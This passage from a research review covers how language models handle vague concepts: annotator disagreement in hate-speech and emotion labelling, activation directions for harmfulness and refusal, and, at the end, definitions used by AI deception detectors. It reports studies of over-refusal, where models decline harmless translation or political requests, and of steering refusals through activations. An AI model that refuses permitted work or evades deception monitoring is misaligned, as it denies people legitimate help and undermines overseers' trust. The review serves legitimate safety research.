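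The model passed one part of the stability test: with the least random setting, it nearly always repeated its decision to act or not when given the same instruction again. It failed the other part, because replacing "drastically" with "dramatically" reversed the decision, although the two words mean almost the same and had produced the same share in the first part of the experiment. An overseer who tested the model only at low starting shares would have had no warning of this reversal.

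The study covers one model and one kind of instruction, and it has no human baseline. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as equivalent, and an employee told to increase something "substantially" from 89 per cent might well object that there isn't room. When Tabach's instructions gave an exact number, the model set that number. An operator who needs a predictable result near a limit can therefore give a number instead of an intensity word.

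## Emotion and hate-speech labels: whether models reproduce human disagreement

People's judgments are the only reference for how much annoyance a comment expresses or how hateful a post is, and people often disagree. Researchers can therefore compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, as they did with the votes on small photographs, instead of with one right label.

### What a majority label leaves out

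Most training sets for content filters keep only the label with the most votes, so a post that two of three annotators call hateful gets the same label as one that all three call hateful.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority voting loses in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. Among the divided posts in the test set, 42.6 per cent had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", so their annotators agreed that the post was objectionable but disagreed about how bad it was.

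This disagreement probably came from the vagueness of the concept rather than from carelessness. The annotators also marked the words that justified their label, and in 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed at this boundary, the two people had more than half of their marked words in common. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs. The first two versions matched the majority label on about 80 per cent of unanimous posts and 58 per cent of divided ones, and the third on 83 and 55 per cent. Much of the drop on divided posts comes from the scoring, although the researchers treat it as a failure that no training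 method repaired. On a post where three annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random would match the majority only 67 per cent of the time.

The models' confidence in their wrong answers is more worrying. When the model trained on majority labels got a post at the hate/offensive boundary wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, although at most one annotator in three had chosen that answer. Training on vote shares lowered this average to 0.65, and using separate outputs lowered it to 0.50.

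Single labels also make errors hard to interpret. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a language model labelled as hateful 748 samples that people had labelled as non-hateful, and did the reverse 270 times. An operator can expect such a filter to err towards "hateful". But with only one final label per sample, we can't tell how many of the 748 were plain mistakes and how many were samples that a larger panel would have disagreed about.

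### Being unsure and knowing that people are divided

A model's confidence normally refers to whether its own answer is correct. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that a model predicting the majority label with 100 per cent confidence makes no calibration error even if 40 per cent of annotators chose the other label, because the majority label counts as correct. A model may also be unsure about a post that annotators agree on, because the post contains slang that every annotator would recognize but the model has rarely seen.

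To estimate how annotators would split on a label, researchers can ask a language model for the label many times and count the answers, or ask it once what percentage of annotators would say yes. The first method measures how much the model's answers vary, which may be unrelated to how much annotators disagree.

A common measure of the gap between two spreads p and q is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their average, m:

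JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. Suppose people split 60/40 over whether a comment expresses annoyance, while a model puts 95 per cent on yes and 5 per cent on no. The average of the two distributions is 77.5/22.5. The people's distribution diverges from that average by 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.775) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.225), or 0.11 bits, and the same calculation for the model gives 0.17. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these two figures, about 0.14 bits. If the model had put 95 per cent on no instead, it would be 0.28.

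Small panels inflate this measure. If the true split in the population is 60/40 but only three people label the comment, their votes can only split 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3. A model that output exactly 60/40 would still diverge from such panels by about 0.09 bits on average.

### Twenty-seven emotions and neutral

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five annotators labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers chose 2,000 comments to include many on which the annotators agreed unanimously and many on which they were completely divided. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on these comments, without examples or extra training. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four randomness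 settings. The researchers calculated the model's spread from the share of its answers that named each emotion.

The average divergence from the human spread was 0.45 bits for Qwen and 0.56 to 0.59 for the others. A much smaller RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions labels scored 0.30, so small panels can't account for most of the gap. Inoshita and colleagues don't report removing RoBERTa's training comments from the 2,000, so some of its lead may come from having seen them. The language models were also far off on comments where all annotators agreed, with divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

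To check whether the models' answers were more spread out where people's were, the researchers correlated the entropy of the models' answers with that of people's. The rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. Even these correlations are hard to interpret as evidence that the models were uncertain where people were, because an answer could name several emotions. A model that returned "annoyance and disapproval" all 40 times would count as evenly split between the two, even though its answer never changed. This probably helps to explain why GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was already 0.22 at the setting with no deliberate randomness.

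The match varied greatly by emotion. The table shows, for some emotions, the correlation across comments between the share of a model's answers that named the emotion and the share of people's labels that did.

| Emotion | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Love | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Admiration | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
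| Anger | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Disapproval | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Approval | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Nervousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

(The main text of the paper gives a slightly wider range for gratitude, 0.59 to 0.76.)

Inoshita and colleagues attribute the pattern to words that reveal the emotion. People who are grateful tend to write "thanks", but approval often has to be inferred from the situation. To test this, the researchers gave each emotion a transparency score, the average of how close its name lies to the comments with that label in an embedding space and the share of those comments that contain a word from a published list for the emotion. Across the 28 categories, the score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how well the models matched people. The evidence for the explanation is moderate, because the correlation for the word list alone was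 only 0.28, which could be due to chance.

If the explanation is right, a high correlation for gratitude shows little about borderline cases. It would come mostly from separating comments that thank someone from comments that don't, which people hardly disagree about. The models did worst on the emotions without giveaway words, where more of the comments are likely to be borderline.

### What calibration repaired

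Some of the errors were consistent. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, while Qwen overused "neutral" by 16 points. Consistent errors can be corrected afterwards, and Inoshita and colleagues tried three methods. The most effective, isotonic regression, fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the expected human rate. The curve never falls as the model's rate rises. For example, if a model chooses disapproval in 80 per cent of its answers on comments where only 40 per cent of people do, the curve maps 0.8 to 0.4. The researchers fitted the curves on four-fifths of the comments and tested them on the rest.

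| Average divergence in bits | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

For the first three models, this correction closed between a quarter and a third of the gap to RoBERTa. It made Qwen slightly worse. The correction is limited because it uses a curve that never falls, which can lower all of a model's disapproval rates but can't reverse the order in which it ranks comments. If a model rates a sarcastic comment as less disapproving than a blunt one and people rate them the other way round, the correction leaves the mistake in place.

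Qwen's answers leaned towards "neutral", which avoids large errors without following people's judgements more closely, so its low divergence can be misleading. The same happened on EmoBank, a set of sentences that people had rated on scales such as unpleasant to pleasant. Qwen's ratings clustered near the middle, and they had the smallest average error of the four models but the lowest correlations with human ratings on all three scales.

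### Asking for the split on hateful posts

Inoshita and colleagues estimated the spread of each model's answers by counting them. Ni and colleagues compared that approach with asking the models directly for a percentage, on tasks that included hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and other models from early 2025. The prompts contained the original annotators' guidelines and told the models to consider possible disagreement.

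Their main measure is based on p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who call a post hateful. This quantity is 0 when people are unanimous and largest when they split evenly. The researchers computed it from the human votes and from the model's estimate of p, then correlated the two. Across all tasks and settings, stated percentages correlated better with human disagreement than counted answers did in 95 per cent of comparisons. Counted answers were usually better at finding the majority label. An operator who samples a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer may therefore get good labels but a poor estimate of how much people disagree.

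On 1,000 randomly chosen Gab posts, the correlation for stated percentages averaged roughly 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the method, and the best single result was 0.46. DeBERTa, a small model related to BERT that the researchers trained on human vote shares, reached 0.55.

The ranking reversed on 200 posts that had divided people almost evenly, with between a third and a half in the minority. On these posts, the best language model's percentage was off by 17 points on average and DeBERTa's by 26. A program that always answered "50 per cent" would be useless on ordinary posts, but here it could never be off by more than 16.7 points, so it would have beaten every system in the main comparison. This shows that the models' percentages were too lopsided when opinion was close to even.

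Models like DeepSeek-R1 have extra training on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. Across all the tasks, they beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18 per cent of comparisons on the most divided texts, although the difference was small for hate speech by itself. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, R1's reasoning relied on all annotators applying the guidelines in the same way, while its counterpart's reasoning took account of people with different backgrounds.

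Training can also reward a model for matching how annotators split. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) have a model give a label, a reason and a confidence, then score the confidence against the annotators' votes. If three out of five people find a text offensive, the answer "offensive, 0.6" gets the full confidence reward of 1, and "offensive, 1.0" gets 0.6. They report that the method reduces overconfidence on borderline texts and carries over to data from outside the training set.

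### Is the disagreement visible in the activations?

All these experiments used only the models' outputs. Researchers have trained many probes for toxicity, but usually on a single label per text that doesn't record how much annotators disagreed. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, a classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, and texts scoring 0.5 or higher count as toxic. Texts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, and the training doesn't require the probe to place the first closer to its decision boundary.

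Such a margin may reflect something fairly crude. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features in the network's early layers that respond to slurs and expletives. This makes the probe's classifications easy to predict but a poor guide to how unsure people are. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation misses how much attitudes to this vary within a community. A probe that depends on slurs could therefore have a very large margin on the very posts people disagree about.

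No published study seems to have trained a probe on annotators' vote shares, although HateXplain and the Gab collection both keep the individual votes needed to do so. Such a probe would be useful to an overseer only if it beat DeBERTa's 0.55 on new posts, since DeBERTa needs only the text.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a model can do harm here even if its label is defensible. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies only one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion and dispute through which people would normally settle its meaning. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity, so a model can collapse the ambiguity of "harmful" either by choosing among physical, emotional and reputational harm or by fixing how much harm is enough.

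They trace the collapse to pressures at several stages. Training rewards a single confident answer and penalizes hedging. Operators then use the model as a classifier that has to return a category, and chat windows pair one question with one polished reply. When a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, the model supplies whatever was most common in its training data.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use content moderation as one example. A platform may define "harmful content" carefully and still leave it unclear whether a wide range of posts are harmful enough to remove. A model that must answer "remove" or "keep" classifies these posts anyway, and the results look as if they followed from the policy. Neither the post's author nor the people who could have revised the policy learn that the case was borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite research in which different models applied different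 implicit definitions of hate speech, so a platform that changes its model supplier could change what it prohibits without anyone rewriting a rule.

The argument is conceptual and relies on examples. It doesn't measure how often collapse occurs or what harm follows. The overconfident errors on HateXplain and the lopsided percentages on Gab posts are consistent with it. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a symptom and agreement as possibly worse, because agreement creates the impression that only one reading exists, so no measurement of agreement could count against their view. They would presumably accept this, since they object to models picking a reading in a way nobody can see or challenge, whichever reading they pick. They also grant that models often have to pick one reading to be useful.

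### The case for one consistent reading

Human moderators' decisions on borderline posts already depend partly on chance. If 60 per cent of a platform's moderators would remove a post, whether it stays up depends on who is on shift. A model that reproduced this disagreement in its decisions would keep changing its ruling on the same post, just as a model that reproduced the Princeton students' disagreement would keep changing its answers about what counts as fruit or furniture. A model with one stable interpretation treats equivalent posts the same way. Users can learn which posts it removes, and a group that feels unfairly treated can submit a hundred similar posts and publish the pattern. It is much harder to support such a complaint when decisions vary by chance.

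Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide some support for this reply. They classified texts for 14 political-science studies and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify the same texts. On one task, the three researchers agreed poorly, at 0.27 on a scale similar to kappa. They then wrote clearer definitions, with explicit rules for mixed cases, and they and the models classified the texts again. Agreement among the three rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at 0.54 to 0.64. The researchers may have been helped by writing the rules and having seen the texts before, but the models had no such advantage, so at least part of the gain must come from the rules. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

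This supports a reading of "hate speech" that someone has written down. A model's reading is implicit. Outsiders can discover it only by testing many posts, and they can contest it only if the operator has to answer them. The reply also assumes that the model's reading is stable, but models are least consistent on borderline texts, where stability matters most to the argument. In the 14 studies, two models disagreed about 8 per cent of the time on texts where the three coders were unanimous and about 25 per cent of the time where they split. For most models, small changes in the prompt also altered more of the verdicts on texts that divided the coders.

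An operator could make consistent decisions and still report disagreement honestly by having a filter apply one published rule to every post and separately state what share of people would probably disagree. The results on Gab posts suggest that today's estimates of that share would be rough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes back to the people who write the policy, because the wording may need to change.

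## Harmful requests: where models draw the line on refusing

A chatbot that declines a request applies a fuzzy concept, as a content filter does, but its decision is an action. Researchers usually measure this action with a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. A refusal rate conflates whether the model represents a request as harmful with whether it refuses, and the two can differ. A model may decline a request that its activations group with harmless ones, or answer one that they group with harmful ones. When a model answers a harmful request, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway, and these problems need different fixes.

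### Difference-of-means directions

To look behind the replies, most researchers use a difference-of-means direction, built from two averages like the "bird" direction described earlier. Group A might be harmful requests that the model refused, and group B harmless ones that it answered. With activations h taken at one layer and one position in the text, usually the last token before the reply, the direction is

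v = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. The score of a new request is h·v, and a natural cut-off is halfway between the two groups' average scores.

The method works with few examples, but v reflects every average difference between the groups. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Refused harmful requests lie at (4, 3) and answered harmless ones at (0, 0). Then v is (0.8, 0.6), the average scores are 5 and 0, and the cut-off is 2.5. A harmful request that the model answers lies at (4, 0) and scores 3.2, above the cut-off. A harmless request that it refuses lies at (0, 3) and scores 1.8, below the cut-off. Predicting refusals from the score would therefore work for every request in the original groups but fail for both of these.

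### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), using models such as Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations slightly later, after the markers that the chat software adds to close the user's turn and open the model's. The activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused it at the second. The two groupings did not always correlate strongly.

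Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers usually read activations at the last token, the later position. Many then treated the direction they found there as a measure of harmfulness too. This error is hard to notice on ordinary test sets, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

Clusters show only that the information is present, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tested what happens when the activations are changed. Pushing them along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to interpret a harmless request as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement about harm. In one test, the model had to answer a question about the request with "Certainly" or "No". The two directions pushed the answer in opposite ways, which should not happen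 if they encode the same thing.

According to a LessWrong summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. In such cases, a harmfulness score would wrongly predict that the model would comply. The score could still help an overseer find likely mistaken refusals afterward, by picking out refused requests with low scores.

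### Over-refusal varies with the task

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If these refusals had their own direction in a model's activations, an overseer could predict them by measuring how far a request lies along it. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They placed sensitive text inside ordinary tasks, such as asking whether the sentence "How to kill a person?" is positive or negative in sentiment. They then computed two difference-of-means directions by subtracting the mean activation for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful requests and from the mean for refused harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17, so they overlapped only partly.

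The explanation lies in how the middle layers arrange requests. Activations there cluster mainly by task, with translations near other translations whatever the text to be translated. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. It peaked at 0.45 when requests were grouped by task, but at only 0.17 when requests within one task were grouped by whether they were refused or answered. Llama's representation of a translation request it wrongly refuses therefore lies among those of the translation requests it answers, not among those of refused harmful requests. The average refused translation request is a short step from the average answered one,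 and the corresponding step for sentiment analysis has a different direction. A single average over all tasks captures only what these steps have in common.

Maskey and colleagues extended the data to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, and added two more models, to see how much the tasks' directions have in common. For each model, they calculated what percentage of the tasks' separate directions a single best direction could capture. This would be 100 per cent if every task had the same direction.

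| Model | Captured for over-refusal | Captured for harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

A single direction summarizes harmful refusals fairly well in all three models, but over-refusal is clearly different only in Llama. The cosine between the average directions for harmful refusal and over-refusal was 0.67 for Llama in the larger set and 0.90 for Gemma, an angle of only 26 degrees. The researchers describe the over-refusal result as established on Llama and weaker elsewhere. Even Llama's over-refusals cover a limited variety of tasks. All 48 in the original data came from translation and sentiment analysis, and two-thirds of the 233 in the larger set came from requests to pick out keywords.

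Researchers also intervened on activations to alter refusal. In Llama, an intervention based on the single global direction affected correct refusals more than mistaken ones, while one adapted to each task affected mistaken refusals more, so the difference in geometry matters for behaviour. A probe told the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly from the first layers onwards, but this is weaker evidence. The two kinds of request came from different datasets, and Maskey and colleagues warn that the probe may simply have recognized the wording.

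An overseer could forecast some of these refusals from the name of the task alone. Llama refused 37 per cent of the harmless requests for translation, 28 per cent of those for sentiment analysis and 24 per cent of those for keywords, but fewer than 2 per cent of those to label parts of speech or to shuffle words or letters. To be useful, a forecast from the model's activations would have to be more accurate than one from the task name.

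Labeling refusals as "over-refusals" also means deciding some doubtful cases in advance. Maskey and colleagues count a refusal as mistaken if the task is benign, even if the text is sensitive. That seems right when the task is to translate a question about making chlorine gas, but less obviously right when it is to translate instructions for making it. For open-ended tasks such as continuing a passage, they treat a refusal as defensible if the reply could repeat harmful content. These rules give clear labels, but the researchers didn't ask a panel of people where they would draw the line. The study can therefore show where Llama departs from the researchers' line, but not whether it is uncertain about the same cases as people.

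### The same request, twenty-five times

The models discussed so far reply immediately, but reasoning models first write out their working in a chain of thought. This can run to many sentences, and the decision to refuse could come at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the outcome depends on the chain of thought. They assembled 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five public test sets. Some models refused most of these, so the researchers added 500 more borderline requests for the sampling experiment. In this experiment, each of four models wrote five chains of thought per request and five replies per chain, giving up to 25 replies per request. Another model scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer.

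The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first over all replies to a request and then over replies that share a chain of thought.

| Model | Average score | Spread for one request | Spread for one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
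| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The paper doesn't count the requests with mixed results, but these averages imply a minimum. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so for the average to reach 0.212, the scores must have varied on at least 42 per cent of the requests. The same calculation gives at least 46 per cent for the second DeepSeek model, 21 per cent for Qwen3 and 9 per cent for GPT-OSS. Some of this variation is between a cautious answer and a full one, so a model may never have refused some of these requests.

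Yamaguchi and colleagues also selected requests where the choice of chain clearly decided the outcome. They required a spread of at least 0.43 across all replies and almost none among replies from the same chain. With five chains and all-or-nothing scores, only a split of two chains against three meets this condition. DeepSeek's Llama model and GPT-OSS each had at least 32 such requests.

Some of the examples are plainly borderline. Asked to help write a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, GPT-OSS complied after two of its chains and refused after three. It split the same way when asked which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger suicidal feelings, a question that could come from a worried teacher. But DeepSeek's Llama model also split two to three on a request to teach someone identity theft, which hardly anyone would consider borderline. Mixed replies therefore don't show that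 a request is borderline, since they may only mean that the model had little training to refuse harmful requests. No safety-specific training is documented for the two DeepSeek models.

This randomness limits how well a model's activations can predict its replies. Before the model starts writing, its activations are the same in all 25 runs of a request. If two chains of thought lead to an answer and three to a refusal, a measurement at that point can at best give the odds, and it can't predict individual replies correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. A measurement taken after the chain of thought could do much better, particularly for GPT-OSS, whose outcome is almost fixed by then.

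Models differ in how early they settle on refusing or complying. The researchers cut reasoning chains short after each sentence and had the model finish each one ten times. On the mixed requests, the outcome often settled after the first sentence in DeepSeek's Llama model, but gradually in GPT-OSS. In the Llama model, two opening sentences could mean nearly the same thing, yet one would lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The model therefore fails the stability test on rewordings of its own text, even when the user's request stays the same. The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek's Qwen model. Both models were trained to imitate the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which may explain the similarity.

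Agreement across the whole group was poor. On 487 requests that the researchers had set aside, GPT-OSS refused 93 per cent and DeepSeek's Qwen model refused 30 per cent, so the two must have differed on more than 60 per cent of the requests.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then extracted difference-of-means directions for refusal from the original 1,946 requests, leaving out the 487. For a direction at the end of the prompt, they kept a request only if at least 80 per cent of its scores were below 0.2 or at least 80 per cent were above 0.8. This excluded mixed requests, so the direction rests on clear cases, apart from the few stray replies the rule allows. For a second direction, taken from the chains of thought, they kept each chain whose five replies all went the same way. A mixed request could still contribute, because each of its chains may lead to five matching replies. The two directions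 generally had a low cosine similarity, so an overseer would get different readings from them.

The researchers used the directions to alter refusals, which worked in all four models but less reliably than in models that reply without reasoning. They did not use the directions to predict how the models would respond to the discarded requests. The data for that test already exist, since each discarded request has up to 25 scored replies. If a direction built from clear cases also ranked the mixed requests by how often the model refuses them, an overseer could use it to estimate the chance of a refusal before the model starts writing.

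### Does a small margin warn of a wrong verdict?

The experiments in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) include margins and test Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same requests in 23 languages. In ten languages that are common on the web, the models refused 87.9 per cent of the harmful requests. In six that are rare online, they refused 43.9 per cent of the harmful requests and about 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

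To test whether the models had failed to detect the harm, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the ten common languages and used it to score requests in the others. They measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, but it was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which a model rarely refused.

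However, harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages. Suppose they score between 6 and 8 in English and between 3 and 5 in a rare language, while harmless ones stay below 2 in both. Every harmful request scores above every harmless one in each language, so the AUC is 1 in both, but a cut-off of 5.5 catches every harmful request in English and none in the rare language. An overseer who sets a cut-off in one language, for example to keep false alarms at a fixed rate, therefore can't assume it will work in another. In the experiment, one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the cut-off.

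The direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. The researchers read it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found clusters for refusal rather than harmfulness, and computed it from languages in which the models refused most harmful requests. It must contain something besides refusal, since it separates harmful from harmless requests even where the models rarely refuse. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so some of the separation could reflect differences in style or subject matter.

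Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier from ten such directions and set its cut-off for each rare language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. They intervened on the activations, making refusal more likely for requests the classifier labelled harmful and less likely for the rest. Refusals of harmful requests in the rare languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from about 10 to 12.7 per cent. The next table shows the average margin, which is the distance between a request's classifier score and the cut-off. Margins are comparable only within a row because the scale differs between models.

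| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

In every model, the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse after the intervention lay closer to the cut-off on average than those the intervention corrected. Harmless requests that the model newly refused also lay closer than those it continued to answer. This pattern is what an overseer would want, but part of it is built in, because the classifier's decision determines which way the intervention pushes, and any reasonable classifier makes most of its mistakes near its cut-off. The averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. With group averages of 0.394 and 0.319, as in Llama, distance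 from the cut-off could be almost useless for judging a single request.

The paper also reports how often the classifier's verdict on harmful requests matched the final reply, which allows a more direct check. A match means the model refused a request labelled harmful or did not refuse one labelled harmless. The first two columns below are derived from these figures.

| Model | Verdict matches reply | Kappa | Unrefused requests that the classifier had labelled harmful |
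|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.30 | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 0.92 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.36 | 50.3% |

For Gemma, the classifier predicted almost every reply. For Qwen and Llama, it did little better than chance, even though the intervention was pushing both models to follow its labels. The classifier had correctly labelled two-thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse, so a better cut-off would not have helped with those. A small margin is therefore a reasonable cue for checking a request, but a large margin reliably predicted the reply only in Gemma.

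The harmful requests came from collections of plainly dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so a speaker of the language would have classified most of them without hesitation. A small margin here probably reflects the model's limited ability in the language, or a machine translation that lost part of the meaning, rather than doubt about what counts as harmful. Whether margins shrink on requests that people would argue about in English remains untested.

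### Training on both sides of the line

When a model misjudges requests near the boundary, developers can add training examples from that region. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B and political persuasion. In its setting, an operator wants an assistant to answer factual questions about an election but refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation. Both kinds of request are about politics, so a model that avoids the subject would fail.

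The researchers first trained the model to refuse harmful political requests, without any harmless examples. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent, and unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of the 250 safe requests in XSTest, up from 2 per cent. These requests only sound dangerous, such as one about how to kill a computer process. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would have missed these refusals and reported a near-perfect result.

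General harmless examples reduced the damage, but the effect depended on their source. In a separate comparison, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2 per cent when another model wrote the example answers and 5.2 per cent when Qwen3 wrote them itself and a checking model approved them. The rate of unsafe replies was modestly higher with Qwen3's own answers.

To work on the boundary directly, the researchers generated pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in what the user wants done. For example, one request might ask how postal voting works, and the other might ask for messages that mislead a group of voters about it. They added the harmless request from about 5,000 pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

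| Requests refused | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless half | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful half | 91.88% | 87.72% |

After the extra training, the number of mistaken refusals fell from 507 to 64, while the number of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189. That is 443 fewer mistakes of the first kind and 64 more of the second, a ratio of about seven to one. An operator who considers answering a harmful request ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one would still prefer the model without the extra training. A different mix of training examples might suit that operator better, since the proportions of each kind can be changed.

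The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing, because the added examples were also harmless requests about politics, and 5,000 unpaired ones might have produced part of the same improvement. The test pairs came from a different source of prompts but the same kind of generator as the training pairs, so the model could have learned something about how the generator phrases harmless requests. The experiment covers one topic and mainly one model.

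Pairs of this kind test the boundary better than a collection of crimes and recipes does, because a model can't tell the halves apart by subject. But a pair isn't necessarily a borderline case. The generator varied the pairs from clear to borderline, and the published rates combine the whole range. The researchers also set the labels when they built the pairs, rather than by collecting people's votes, and López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between persuasion and legitimate information a normative choice by whoever deploys the model. Several human votes on each half would show whether people also hesitate over the 64 harmless requests that the model still refuses.

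## Deception: what detectors do with white lies, fiction and omission

People can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but the text alone is often not enough to tell whether a statement is deceptive. For example, "I don't know the answer" is a lie only if the speaker knows the answer. Researchers therefore try to detect deception from a model's activations, where they hope to find evidence of what the model represents as true.

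### The doubtful cases

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Other researchers look for statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. The two definitions classify clear cases the same way but differ on doubtful ones.

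| Case | States something it believes to be false? | Tries to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | Yes | Yes, but with kind intentions |
| Fiction for a reader who knows it is fiction | Only if a story counts as stating things | No |
| Role-play as a dishonest character | Unclear | Unclear |
| Misleading omission | No | Yes |
| Lie told on instruction | Usually | Unclear, since it may only be obeying |
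| False belief sincerely stated | No | No |

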